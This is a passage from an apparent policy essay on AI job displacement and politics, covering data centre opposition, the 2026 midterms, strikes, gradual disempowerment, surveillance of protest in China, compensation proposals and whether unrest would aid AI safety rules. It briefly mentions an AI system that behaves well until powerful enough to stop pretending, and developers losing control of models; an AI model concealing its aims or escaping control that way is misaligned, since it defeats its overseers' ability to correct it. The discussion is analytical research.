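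Data centres became a political issue, whereas factory robots did not in 2016, perhaps partly because data centres are easier to oppose. A data centre has an address, a planned opening date and local officials who can refuse permission. People who suspect they missed out on a job interview because of AI have nothing similar to oppose. Anger about work could therefore lead people to oppose data centres, although the available surveys do not show how often this happens.

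### The midterm elections of November 2026

In November 2026, voters decided against development in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres. These results are strong evidence of how voters felt in those places, but they don't represent the whole country, because a community is much more likely to vote on a data centre if it has an organised opposition. Voters were also deciding only whether they wanted certain kinds of building nearby, so someone who used AI every day and had no wish to restrict it could still have voted against development.

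The effect on national politics is harder to measure. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape important races as Democrats won control of Congress. Political groups that favoured faster AI development spent heavily but struggled to win. The best known of them, Leading the Future, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

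Prices and war also mattered in the election, and a vote for a congressional candidate does not show which issue decided it. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so the Democrats might have won without any backlash against AI. Anger about high electricity bills could be counted as a reaction to either prices or data centres. The AI industry's spending may have failed because its groups backed candidates who would have lost anyway, or because their support put voters off.

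It is reasonable to conclude that data centres had become a useful campaign issue and decided some local contests, but their effect on control of Congress remains unknown. Researchers could get closer to measuring it by adapting the method Aidt and Franck used for the election of 1831. They would compare the change in the vote near a contested data centre with the change in similar places where nobody had proposed one.

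### Strikes and bargaining over AI

Workers who protested specifically about AI and jobs mostly did so through their unions. In July 2025 TikTok's content moderators in Berlin went on strike over a plan to replace about 150 of them with AI and outside contractors. Their union, ver.di, wanted better severance pay and longer notice. Moderators decide which videos break the platform's rules. The strikers knew that AI would take over this work, and they knew who had made the plan and which colleagues it would affect.

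Other workers acted before machines had replaced them. In 2025 American video game performers ended a nearly year-long strike after winning rules on consent and disclosure for digital copies of their voices and movements. In an advisory ballot that December, 99 per cent of voting members of Equity, the British actors' union, backed refusing digital scanning on set in order to secure protections against AI. In January 2026, after Hyundai had announced plans to use humanoid robots in its American factory from 2028, its South Korean union said it would not allow a single one into its workplaces without an agreement.

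Like the dockers, these groups tried to bargain while employers still needed them. Actors could hold up a production by refusing a scan. The Berlin moderators were in the weakest position, because their employer already had a replacement ready and a strike might only have made it more eager to switch. In all these disputes, the link between AI and threatened jobs was much clearer than in the attacks of April 2026, and the workers used strikes, ballots and contracts. These few cases do not show that unions prevent violence, since most workers without unions have not attacked anyone either.

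## Concession or repression when governments need workers less

If AI could do most of the work in an economy, a government might be in a similar position to the employer of the Berlin content moderators. It would lose less from a strike and so have less reason to grant concessions.

### What workers have had to offer

Strikes and revolts have won concessions partly because states needed the people who took part. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists labour, taxes and military service as things that citizens supply to the state. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a willing army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people may allow a coup or refuse to help, as people did when the English authorities called for volunteers against the Swing rioters.

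Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people even more than elections do, and that AI could weaken it. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies depends less on what its citizens earn. Automated weapons and surveillance need fewer soldiers and police, and could stop a protest before it grew. Competition between states also encourages them to replace workers, because a country that kept people in jobs machines did better would fall behind. In this scenario, people permanently lose their influence through many small decisions that seem sensible, without any AI system trying to seize power.

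The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or minerals. Resource-rich countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty than others, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Some writers expect AI to cause a similar "intelligence curse". They argue that governments and companies invest in people because educated, healthy people bring in more tax and profit. Once AI generates the revenue instead, schools and salaries would no longer pay for themselves. The effect could be stronger than with oil, because oil eventually runs out and oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

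But oil states differ widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences largely to threats of revolt, which led Oman's rulers to buy support with public services. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that models process), is therefore wrong to include Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty.

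Oman's example shows that rulers who do not need their people's taxes may still pay for their welfare if they fear a revolt. The argument about lost bargaining power therefore depends heavily on whether AI makes revolt less of a threat.

### The government's calculation

In simplified form, a government does better to grant a concession when

cost of the concession < output lost to strikes and unrest + cost of repression + political cost of refusing.

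Suppose strikers demand a benefit costing 3 per cent of national income a year. Refusing would cost 4 per cent in lost output and 1 per cent in policing, so the government grants the benefit. AI then takes over most of the strikers' work, which cuts the lost output to 1 per cent, and surveillance halves the policing bill. Refusing now costs 1.5 per cent, so it is cheaper for the government to refuse.

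But AI could also make the country richer. If national income tripled, the same benefit would cost only 1 per cent of it, and paying would again be cheaper than refusing. An election would give the government another reason to pay. However, people in a much richer country might demand much more, since relative deprivation depends on what they think they are entitled to.

The share of work that people do is a poor guide to their bargaining power. The dockers were few but powerful because they were hard to replace. If AI did 95 per cent of an economy's work but still needed technicians to maintain its power supply, those technicians could demand a lot while everyone else could demand very little. The power to stop an economy could also pass to the owners of AI. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) suggests that AI companies might be able to cut off a country's access to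 their systems, which would be the equivalent of calling a national strike. Carvalho presents this as part of an unlikely but catastrophic scenario.

### Would voters keep their power?

Citizens who have lost all other leverage could still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that voters could direct some of the returns from automation to people who lose their jobs. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, calls the underlying process "re-equilibration". Politicians risk losing office if they ignore a widespread loss, so they respond with training, payments or limits on the technology.

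Rich democracies have also proved durable. Boix counts 69 collapses of democracy between 1800 and 2007, none of them in a country with an income per person above $10,000. Evidence from oil producers is encouraging too. The economists Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already highly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its public oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person.

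All of these democracies still needed their citizens to work, so their record cannot show whether democracy would survive if that need disappeared. Boix's argument also assumes that the shock is not too sudden and that politicians answer to voters rather than donors. The richest 0.01 per cent of American households supplied between 10 and 15 per cent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, but 40 per cent in 2012. Brookings' *AI's Economic Peril to Democracy* warns of a vicious circle in which inequality weakens democracy and a weaker democracy does less to reduce inequality. Political spending does not always win elections, though, as the AI industry's political groups found in the 2026 midterms.

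Votes could protect people long after their work had lost its value. But when governments have ignored elections, citizens have relied on strikes, mass protest and soldiers who refuse orders. AI might weaken these powers, which would leave people with less to fall back on if a government ignored their votes.

Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Income from AI would go to the people who owned it, and governments could heavily tax any wages that AI systems earned. Unless the systems failed to serve their owners' interests, Davidson expects a small number of capital owners, executives and officials to end up with most of the power. That would be a different catastrophe from humanity as a whole losing control, but unemployed workers would have just as little bargaining power. Davidson also argues that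 people could respond as the problem developed, because it would arrive gradually, but they would have to do so while protest and voting still worked.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that people would form movements and counter-movements, and that their expectations about AI could set off a serious conflict before the technology advanced as far as they feared. This is a fair objection to any forecast that merely extends current trends, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and revolution, and argue that surveillance would make them less effective.

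One of them, David Duvenaud, told 80,000 Hours that many unemployed people might become "full-time activists", since their income would depend on what they could persuade the government to pay. He expects governments to find this so destabilising that they take power away from citizens. Duvenaud and Jedlička both expect people to resist, but disagree mainly about whether resistance would change the outcome.

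### Facial recognition and protest in China

There is some direct evidence that AI helps a government suppress unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines two sets of records on China. One lists 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from GDELT, a database built from news reports. The other contains nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, which show where and when the authorities bought facial-recognition AI.

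Researchers found that local unrest led to more purchases of facial recognition, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The second result is harder to establish, because protests usually die down after a peak whether or not anyone installs cameras. The researchers therefore looked at weather that makes it easier for people to gather in the streets. Such weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less.

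The purchases also helped the AI industry. Firms that won contracts went on to develop more new products for both government and commercial customers, and firms without contracts suffered no detectable harm. Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI helps keep the Chinese regime in power, and that the regime's spending on political control encourages further AI innovation. Each outbreak of unrest could therefore make the next one easier to repress.

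Boix explains that autocrats who punish critics seldom know who their opponents are, because people hide their views. Surveillance helps them arrest particular people, which costs less and provokes less anger than punishing whole towns. The British government of 1812, by contrast, had to send an army against the Luddites.

The findings are limited evidence about an AI transition. China censors news reports, so if the places that bought cameras also became better at suppressing news, unrest would appear to fall more than it did. The incidents concerned grievances of all kinds, not just lost jobs. A system that discourages local protests might still fail against a national movement with millions of participants.

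The same four economists looked beyond China in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023). Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese facial-recognition AI, especially in years of domestic unrest. Those imports coincided with a decline in the quality of the countries' institutions. The import pattern suggests that governments elsewhere respond to unrest similarly, but the paper does not test whether the technology reduced protest there. Boix expects countries with strong courts and an active civil society to restrict such uses of AI.

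### Divided workers

Governments and employers will face less pressure to make concessions if workers do not act together. Balcazar, in *AI taking your job isn't the only problem, it's dividing workers too*, thinks a united movement against AI is unlikely because the technology makes some workers more productive while replacing others. He compares an assembler and a machine specialist on an American production line. The assembler earns about 70 per cent of the specialist's wage and has reason to protest as machines take over the work. The specialist can earn more by running the machines, and so would lose more pay by striking. A successful strike might even narrow the wage gap at the specialist's expense.

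Balcazar contrasts this with the Luddites, whose skills all lost value at the same time and who had little chance to retrain. He overstates the contrast, since the Luddite trades mostly fought separate campaigns. His main point is still plausible, and it fits the finding that British workers who gained from computing moved towards the governing party.

Division makes a large uprising less likely, but it doesn't prevent small groups or individuals from turning to violence. It also makes lawful bargaining harder, and Balcazar expects it to leave more economic and political power with the highest earners. The division might not last, because AI that helps specialists this year may replace them later. By then, however, the assemblers would have lost their jobs and could no longer strike.

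### Compensation on offer in 2025 and 2026

Politicians, economists and AI companies have proposed many ways to compensate people for lost work. The table lists some of the main American ideas.

| Proposal | Who would gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger unemployment insurance | People who lose a job | Usually excludes those who never had one |
| Wage insurance, which pays part of the difference between an old wage and a lower new one | People who take worse-paid work | No help to those who find no work |
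| Automation Adjustment Assistance, from Anthropic in October 2025 | Workers displaced by automation | Someone has to decide whether automation was the cause |
| A 32-hour week with no loss of pay, from OpenAI in 2026 | People still in work | No direct help to the unemployed |
| A public wealth fund or government stakes in AI firms | Potentially every citizen | Depends on the firms' profits and on who controls the fund |

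The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for unemployment insurance. Nobody knows which workers AI will displace, so a scheme that covers job loss from any cause is safer than one designed for a particular group. A decade ago, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people stop training as radiologists, but radiology jobs have since become more popular than ever. Unemployment insurance already exists in all 50 states, although it struggled to handle the volume of claims during the COVID-19 pandemic and still has gaps in its coverage.

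Unemployment insurance works best for people between jobs, while wage insurance is better suited to call-centre workers who find other office jobs at lower pay. If someone's salary fell from $50,000 to $40,000, a scheme that covered half the loss would pay $5,000 a year. The United States ran a limited version for older workers who had lost their jobs to imports. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that it got people back to work sooner.

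Neither scheme would be enough if there were few jobs to return to. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys policies for a transition that could end with machines doing all essential work. It notes that ownership of capital is highly concentrated, while the ability to work is naturally spread across the population because nobody can accumulate extra brains. Replacing labour with AI would therefore increase inequality unless governments intervened, which is an argument for giving the public a share of the capital.

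By June 2026 this idea had support from politicians who agree on little else. Garekar reports that President Trump was preparing to discuss government stakes in AI companies with their leaders. On 1 June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on AI companies' stock to create a national wealth fund. Senator Elizabeth Warren preferred higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and AI infrastructure.

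A public stake would bring in money without anyone having to prove that AI took their job. But if the government controlled the shares, citizens would depend on it much as the people of an oil state do, and it could decide how much to give them. Boix describes an alternative in which each person receives some capital at birth and can spend only the income from it. A later government could still confiscate the capital, though that would probably attract more attention than cutting a benefit.

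### Who makes the bargain, and when

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Hall (2026) argues that AI companies cannot settle these questions in advance, because major social contracts come from political conflict. President Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from sit-down strikes, a mass campaign for old-age pensions and the populist senator Huey Long. The British welfare state followed wartime mobilisation and decades of labour organising. Hall compares the companies' plans to a settlement offer from one side in a negotiation that has not started. He expects displaced workers to demand much more once they organise, such as bans on AI in some industries or a right to refuse automation.

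Hall predicts a serious backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. Hall admits that this threshold is arbitrary, but bases it on estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. Those estimates come mostly from ordinary recessions. An AI boom could destroy jobs while profits soared, giving a government more money to share and the unemployed more reason to feel cheated. Sanders proposed taking half of the companies' stock only weeks after Hall's essay, while layoffs were still low, which suggests that politicians can make ambitious demands before mass unemployment begins.

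Hall wants better measurement of job losses and commitments that take effect automatically, rather than a finished settlement. For example, an AI company could promise to share its profits with the public if unemployment passed an agreed level. This would avoid spending heavily on a crisis that might never come.

*Position* recommends the opposite timing, urging governments to tax AI early, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about bargaining power, this is a strong objection to waiting, because the job losses that united people might also leave them too weak to win much. Hall's automatic commitments could solve the problem only if companies and later governments could not cancel them, and the same difficulty arises in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

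### Does compensation reduce unrest?

The evidence that support for displaced workers prevents unrest is mostly indirect. The study of European budget cuts and the dockers' agreement of 1960 both suggest this effect, but neither tests for it.

In 2006 India began a scheme that promised each rural household up to 100 days of paid work a year. In *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?* (2020), the economist Thiemo Fetzer found that before the scheme, poor monsoons reduced rural incomes and led to more conflict. After it began, the link between rainfall and conflict weakened, and violence was persistently lower. This fits the economists' account of rioting, in which people with paid work have more to lose.

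Gaurav Khanna and Laura Zimmermann, however, found in *Guns and Butter?* (2017) that the scheme at first increased violence connected with India's Maoist insurgency. They compared districts that narrowly qualified for the scheme's early phases with districts that narrowly missed out. One possible reason is that the scheme made villagers more willing to give the police information, which led to more police operations and to rebel attacks on civilians. The two results are compatible if the scheme first helped the state to fight the rebels and later made poor harvests less dangerous.

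Both studies concern poor farming districts with an armed insurgency, and the scheme offered work rather than cash. They suggest that public jobs could reduce violence among people whose income has suddenly fallen, but they provide little evidence about how a laid-off accountant would respond to a monthly payment. To help find out, a government could introduce wage insurance or public jobs in randomly chosen areas first, then compare protest, crime and political violence there with levels elsewhere. Because violence over automation is rare, the trial would need to cover very many people.

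## Whether unrest would weaken or strengthen AI safety rules

A government can calm people who have lost work without making AI safer. It might offer wage insurance, keep AI out of certain jobs or stop data centre construction, but none of these would require a developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Since early 2025, writers on AI policy have disagreed about whether anger over jobs would increase support for safety rules or displace them.

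### Competition for political attention

Anton Leicht, a policy analyst who is now a fellow at the think tank Carnegie, predicted in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* in February 2025 that jobs could dominate the politics of AI and crowd out other concerns. He reasoned that people notice when they or their friends lose work and vote accordingly, and that politicians are used to promising jobs. When OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion computing project, at the White House in January 2025, reporters repeatedly asked about unemployment. Leicht expected proposals unrelated to jobs, including safety rules, to make fewer headlines and lead to fewer bills.

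Leicht thought safety advocates would then have to choose between three risky strategies. They could ally with threatened workers, as supporters of the Californian safety bill SB 1047 did in 2024 when they won the backing of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. That would suit anyone who wanted AI to slow down, but it would make officials who favoured the technology less receptive to safety rules. They could ally with the industry, since many advocates also believe advanced AI could do great good, but they would risk sharing the blame if voters turned against it. Or they could stay out of the quarrel and offer technical proposals to both sides. He doubted this would be enough to secure costly measures such as slowing development, because politicians rarely take risks for something neither side has asked for.

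In mid-2025, Leicht warned in *AI & Jobs* that politicians wanted to act on job losses but had no workable policies. They might copy old ones, such as the limits on automation in American ports, and stop listening to AI experts who had nothing better to offer. In another essay that summer, Leicht wrote that it would be a mistake to count on job losses to produce strong AI regulation. Republicans were in power during the AI boom and had tied themselves to the companies behind it, so they had good reason to tell voters that AI would exchange urban office jobs for construction and industrial jobs elsewhere, rather than admit that it needed restraining.

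By 2026 Leicht was recommending different approaches to jobs and AI safety rules. In *Seductive Salience*, he argued that jobs would become a prominent issue whatever anyone did, so experts should prepare good policies for politicians to pick up. He argued that safety rules for frontier AI needed precision, and that advocates should keep them out of the public argument for as long as they could. He believed that once an AI issue becomes prominent, its fate depends more on prices, unemployment and the national mood than on the merits of a bill. He acknowledged the democratic objection to delaying the public's say, and replied that voters could judge the results at later elections.

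He also said in ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, an interview from the summer of 2026, that "a pause on AI deployment definitely follows from 10% unemployment," but he was not sure that a pause on development would follow. People who had lost work would want AI out of their workplaces, but companies could keep building stronger models and using them internally. Those models could still be stolen, and developers could still lose control of them. A pause on deployment alone might satisfy the protesters while leaving the worst dangers in place.

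Leicht's 2025 prediction has been only partly right so far. Electricity and water have done more than jobs to make AI a local political issue, and three states have passed frontier safety laws. But governments do seem to address the complaints they hear. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, President Trump had by March 2026 accepted some regulation on child safety and electricity prices in response to public discontent.

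### Job fears as a source of support

Other campaigners think that safety rules will fail without a popular movement behind them. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that safety advocates can never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with larger groups that will mobilise over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy regards these issues as symptoms of the same problem that worries people who fear extinction, which is that a few investors and executives have too much unchecked power.

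Warnings of extinction have drawn small crowds. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt frontier AI development, held its largest protest yet in London in February 2026, with about 300 people attending. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, compares this with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and ended the project. The comparison exaggerates the difference in support, because signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest.

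For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested their appeal on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst. The study only compared the messages with one another, so we can't tell from it whether even the best one would make anybody act. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI risks.

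Jobs did less well in a British trial by the research group Social Change Lab, which had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on its index, job loss 58 and human extinction 14, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Both studies put jobs ahead of extinction, but their results differ on whether jobs are the best issue for a campaign. One reason job loss scored below environmental harm may be that people see it as their own responsibility. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

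*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), the survey of Americans, Germans and Italians that found widespread pessimism about AI and jobs, also included an experiment. Some respondents received an invented political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic one, which warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. Yet the researchers conclude that political messages about AI reduced people's willingness to mobilise overall. Almost 43 per cent of respondents said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but about 3 per cent did.

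A 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, cited by Battiston and colleagues, provides more direct evidence that a threat to someone's own job increases support for regulation. The researchers showed workers videos of an AI model doing one of the main tasks of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. However, "AI regulation" can mean many things, and a worker who wants protection from replacement may have no opinion on whether companies should test if their models can help people make biological weapons.

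Safety rules may be popular even without job fears. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), respondents supported six proposals, including government testing, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. An April 2026 survey by King's College London, reported in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, found that two-thirds of the British public think AI companies should be closely regulated even if that slows development. Getting voters to care enough to punish politicians who do nothing is harder. Job fears could make them care that much, but they might then demand a different law.

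The timing of a warning about AI may matter as much as its content. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about the technology, there was no public backlash to build on (Fortune, 2026). Researchers who resigned in 2026 spoke to a public that was already angry about AI for other reasons.

### Unrest as a route to a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), two philosophers at the University of Oslo, take the idea of an alliance with workers much further in *Automation and its Discontents*. They propose using unrest over automation to win an enforceable international ban on frontier AI research. The ban could be permanent, or it could last until researchers knew how to make advanced AI safe.

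They were responding to *AI Survival Stories*, a 2025 paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne on the ways humanity might survive advanced AI. One of these is a "cultural plateau", in which societies agree to ban dangerous research and enforce the ban. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety work could make such a ban less likely. If engineers prevent small accidents, the public is never alarmed, and companies go on to build something that causes a much larger accident. On this argument, it might be better to let some accidents happen and use them to campaign for a ban.

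Sterri and Skjelbred accept the logic but doubt that accidents would lead to a ban. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fault they had fixed, and a very large one might leave nobody able to respond. There may also be no accident that could prompt a ban, because a dangerous AI system could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. It is also hard to justify deliberately leaving people exposed to serious accidents for a ban that may never come.

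They think mass unemployment would be a better warning. It would be hard to explain away and would affect far more people than are now interested in AI safety. Trade unions would be the core of the movement, and small businesses and employers' organisations might join if AI threatened them too. Unions could also coordinate across borders better than a small group of safety specialists. Workers would demand a freeze on AI to protect their jobs, and the freeze would also protect everyone from more dangerous systems.

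For this to work, displacement would have to be fast. If it were slow, many workers would find other jobs, governments could placate the rest with small concessions, and those who lost out would blame themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". They therefore suggest that safety advocates might, for a time, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on the use of AI and a basic income.

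History gives this theory little support. The speed of earlier displacements did not predict which ones turned violent, and the people of Marienthal, who lost their work within months, mostly gave up on politics. The American dockers won large concessions while they still had jobs and could stop the ports. Workers who wait until they are desperate may no longer have that power.

### How automation could multiply the danger

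Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that the unrest they want to use could make a catastrophe more likely. They call automation a possible "existential risk multiplier" and describe three ways it could raise that risk.

The danger from AI misuse depends on how many people can get hold of a powerful model and how many of them would use it for an atrocity. Unemployment among highly educated people might increase the second number. Efraim Benmelech and colleagues found that Palestinian terrorist groups recruited better-educated suicide attackers when the economy was bad. One armed conflict is a narrow basis for predicting what redundant programmers would do, but even a few recruits could matter if the weapon were dangerous enough. AI may also reduce the skill an attacker needs, in which case anger among people without degrees would matter too.

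Job losses could also produce an authoritarian backlash, which would make international cooperation on a ban less likely. The paper cites a study of Hitler's rise by Gary King and colleagues, which found that unemployed Germans were more inclined to vote Communist, while the Nazis gained most among people who were poor but still had work, such as small shopkeepers and self-employed craftsmen. This resembles Kurer's finding that threatened workers turn to the populist right more than unemployed ones do. The study supports the fear of extremism but also suggests that unemployed and threatened workers may join different movements.

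The remaining danger, for which the evidence is weakest, is that instability at home could worsen relations between countries and raise the risk of nuclear war or engineered pandemics. The paper relies on an article by Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello, who built an index of geopolitical risk from newspaper reports. Their main economic finding is that high geopolitical risk comes before falls in investment and employment, whereas the argument depends on domestic instability raising geopolitical risk.

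Whether the strategy would reduce total risk depends on how likely unrest is to bring about the ban. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent, unrest without a ban raises it to 12 per cent, and a research ban lowers it to 5 per cent. If there would be no ban without unrest, then unrest reduces total risk only if its chance of producing one is above about 29 per cent. Suppose instead that the protesters are seeking a ban on using AI at work, which would leave the risk at 11 per cent. Unrest would then increase total risk even if they were certain to succeed.

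Sterri and Skjelbred agree that a ban on deployment alone would be dangerous. Investors could keep funding research while they waited for the ban to end, and companies would then release much stronger models all at once. Sterri and Skjelbred use this to argue against trying to slow automation early. But it is also a serious problem for their own plan if Leicht is right that angry workers would demand a ban on deployment. They offer no strong reason why a union would care about research that never reached a workplace, except that unions might see it as a future threat.

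### Objections to provoking unrest

The most obvious objection is that the strategy deliberately lets workers suffer. Sterri and Skjelbred call it "ethically dubious" but consider it better than allowing accidents. Business ethics generally permits a firm to replace workers with machines if it gives proper notice, partly because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run. That defence applies much less well to a campaigner who opposes unemployment benefits to make the unemployed angrier than to a firm that automates to cut production costs. The campaigner also plans to stop the technology, which would remove many of the long-run gains that were supposed to justify the harm.

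The harm from job losses could also be large. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. The experts gave only five of these, including inequality and unemployment, more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years even if governments and companies took practical precautions. The threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low, since it included financial losses above $100 billion, but the result makes it hard to treat job losses as a harmless way of attracting attention.

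The unrest could also come too late, since a company can build a dangerous model long before most employers have reorganised their work around AI. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that frontier models are so expensive that investors will insist on profits along the way, so AI should cause widespread automation before it threatens human survival. But a company can earn a great deal from AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, and investors may fund a company for years because they expect profits later. So far, events support the concern about timing. According to ChinaTalk, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had frightened the American government into intervening by the summer of 2026, while unemployment in the country was still low.

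That episode is more favourable to Cappelen and colleagues' argument, because alarm over a dangerous capability led a government that had firmly opposed regulation to act, without anyone deliberately allowing an accident. However, the resulting rules were narrow. Leicht argues that they were designed around hacking, where giving defenders early access to a model lets them repair their software before the model is released. Early access would help much less against a model that could design new diseases.

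The plan would also be hard to carry out openly, because advocates who had publicly helped to speed up automation could hardly then lead the workers it had hurt. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore imagine two groups, one that encourages automation and another that organises the response. They admit that the plan might defeat itself if it became known, and publishing it in a philosophy journal has made discovery more likely. They also treat the AI safety community almost as a single person who follows the plan perfectly. Real organisations disagree, leak and compete for funding, and any one of them could expose the plan by talking to a journalist.

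Even under a successful ban, workers might come to distrust AI safety research because they expect it to eventually let companies build the systems that replace them. In the best case, unions would allow this research to continue while the most capable models stayed frozen.

Safety advocates could keep the alliance without the deception by supporting help for displaced workers and asking unions to support safety rules in return. The workers would then have less reason to riot, but they could trust the advocates more.

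### Whether violence discredits peaceful advocates

In September 2025, seven months before the attack on Sam Altman's home, Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argued that a mass movement would damage the experts it was meant to help. People with other grievances would take it over, opponents would call it a fake grassroots campaign funded by rich donors, and the public would blame respectable organisations for its worst members. Leicht accepted that radical protesters can make moderates look more reasonable, but only if the public can tell the two apart, which is harder in AI safety because they often share funders, friends and arguments.

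Parts of this prediction came true within a year. In *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the right-wing website The Dossier accused Humans First of being a front for the effective altruism movement. After the firebombing, reporters found that the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all other violence. Established organisations were already cautious. In an earlier case, the Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after clips emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman later said he regretted the words.

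Transformer draws the opposite lesson from the attack. The climate movement spent decades warning of disaster without a comparable rise in violence against oil executives, perhaps because it gave frightened people something else to do. On this view, the danger comes from people who hear that everyone may die and have no organisation to join. The Altman suspect's case does not settle the question, because he had found an organisation and his lawyer says he was seriously ill.

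Research on other political causes suggests that violence can either help or harm a cause. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that peaceful protests increased support for the Democrats among nearby white voters. He also measured the effect of the riots that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968, using rainfall as an instrumental variable because rain keeps people off the streets. The riots moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, which may have been enough to decide that year's presidential election. However, Ryan Enos and colleagues found that local voters became more willing to spend money on public schools after the Los Angeles riots of 1992. The English riots of 1830 also increased support for reform among nearby voters.

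In the English case, voters could support a moderate reform that rejected the rioters' methods and gave the rioters very little. Frontier AI safety laws could gain support in the same way if politicians presented them as the sensible alternative to disorder. But all three studies concern large crowds with a widely understood grievance. A lone attacker with unusual beliefs is less likely to persuade anyone that reform is urgent, and more likely to make those beliefs look dangerous.

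### Laws about data centres, jobs and models

People who dislike AI for different reasons can all vote against a data centre without wanting the same law. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between Hollywood writers who strike over AI, residents who oppose a building and researchers who worry about superhuman machines. The table sorts the measures they have asked for by what each one changes. The examples of job protection come from Brookings, and the last column is a judgement.

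| Kind of measure | Example | What it changes | Likely effect on severe harm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on data centres | New York's temporary ban on the largest ones | Where companies build, and how quickly | Small, unless many places act together |
| Limits on AI at work | A rule that a person must approve automated decisions | How employers use AI | Small, since development continues |
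| Help for workers | A right to retraining | Incomes and skills | None directly |
| Frontier safety laws | California's SB 53 | What developers must publish, report or have audited | Moderate at best, depending on enforcement |
| A ban on development | The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Which systems anyone may build | Possibly large, if other countries join |

Limits on data centres are the local measure most likely to affect AI safety, because companies need enormous computing power to train frontier models. The current bans restrict construction but set no requirements for the models themselves. If enough places refused permission, progress might slow. But if a company built in another state instead, the town that refused would avoid the noise and the model would be just as dangerous. Leicht also warns that strict limits in the United States could push development abroad.

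### The AI laws of 2025 and 2026

Worries about livelihoods helped safety laws most clearly by stopping Congress from blocking them. In the summer of 2025, Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1 after an odd coalition formed against it. Leicht describes a fight that ranged from artists in Nashville to guests on *War Room*, the podcast of the nationalist Steve Bannon, who feared that AI would end the world. Many musicians were afraid that AI copies of their voices would cost them work, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee took up their cause. Their opposition was lawful protest rather than unrest, and it mattered because the coalition only had to agree on opposing the ban. If the ban had passed, it could have prevented the state safety laws that followed.

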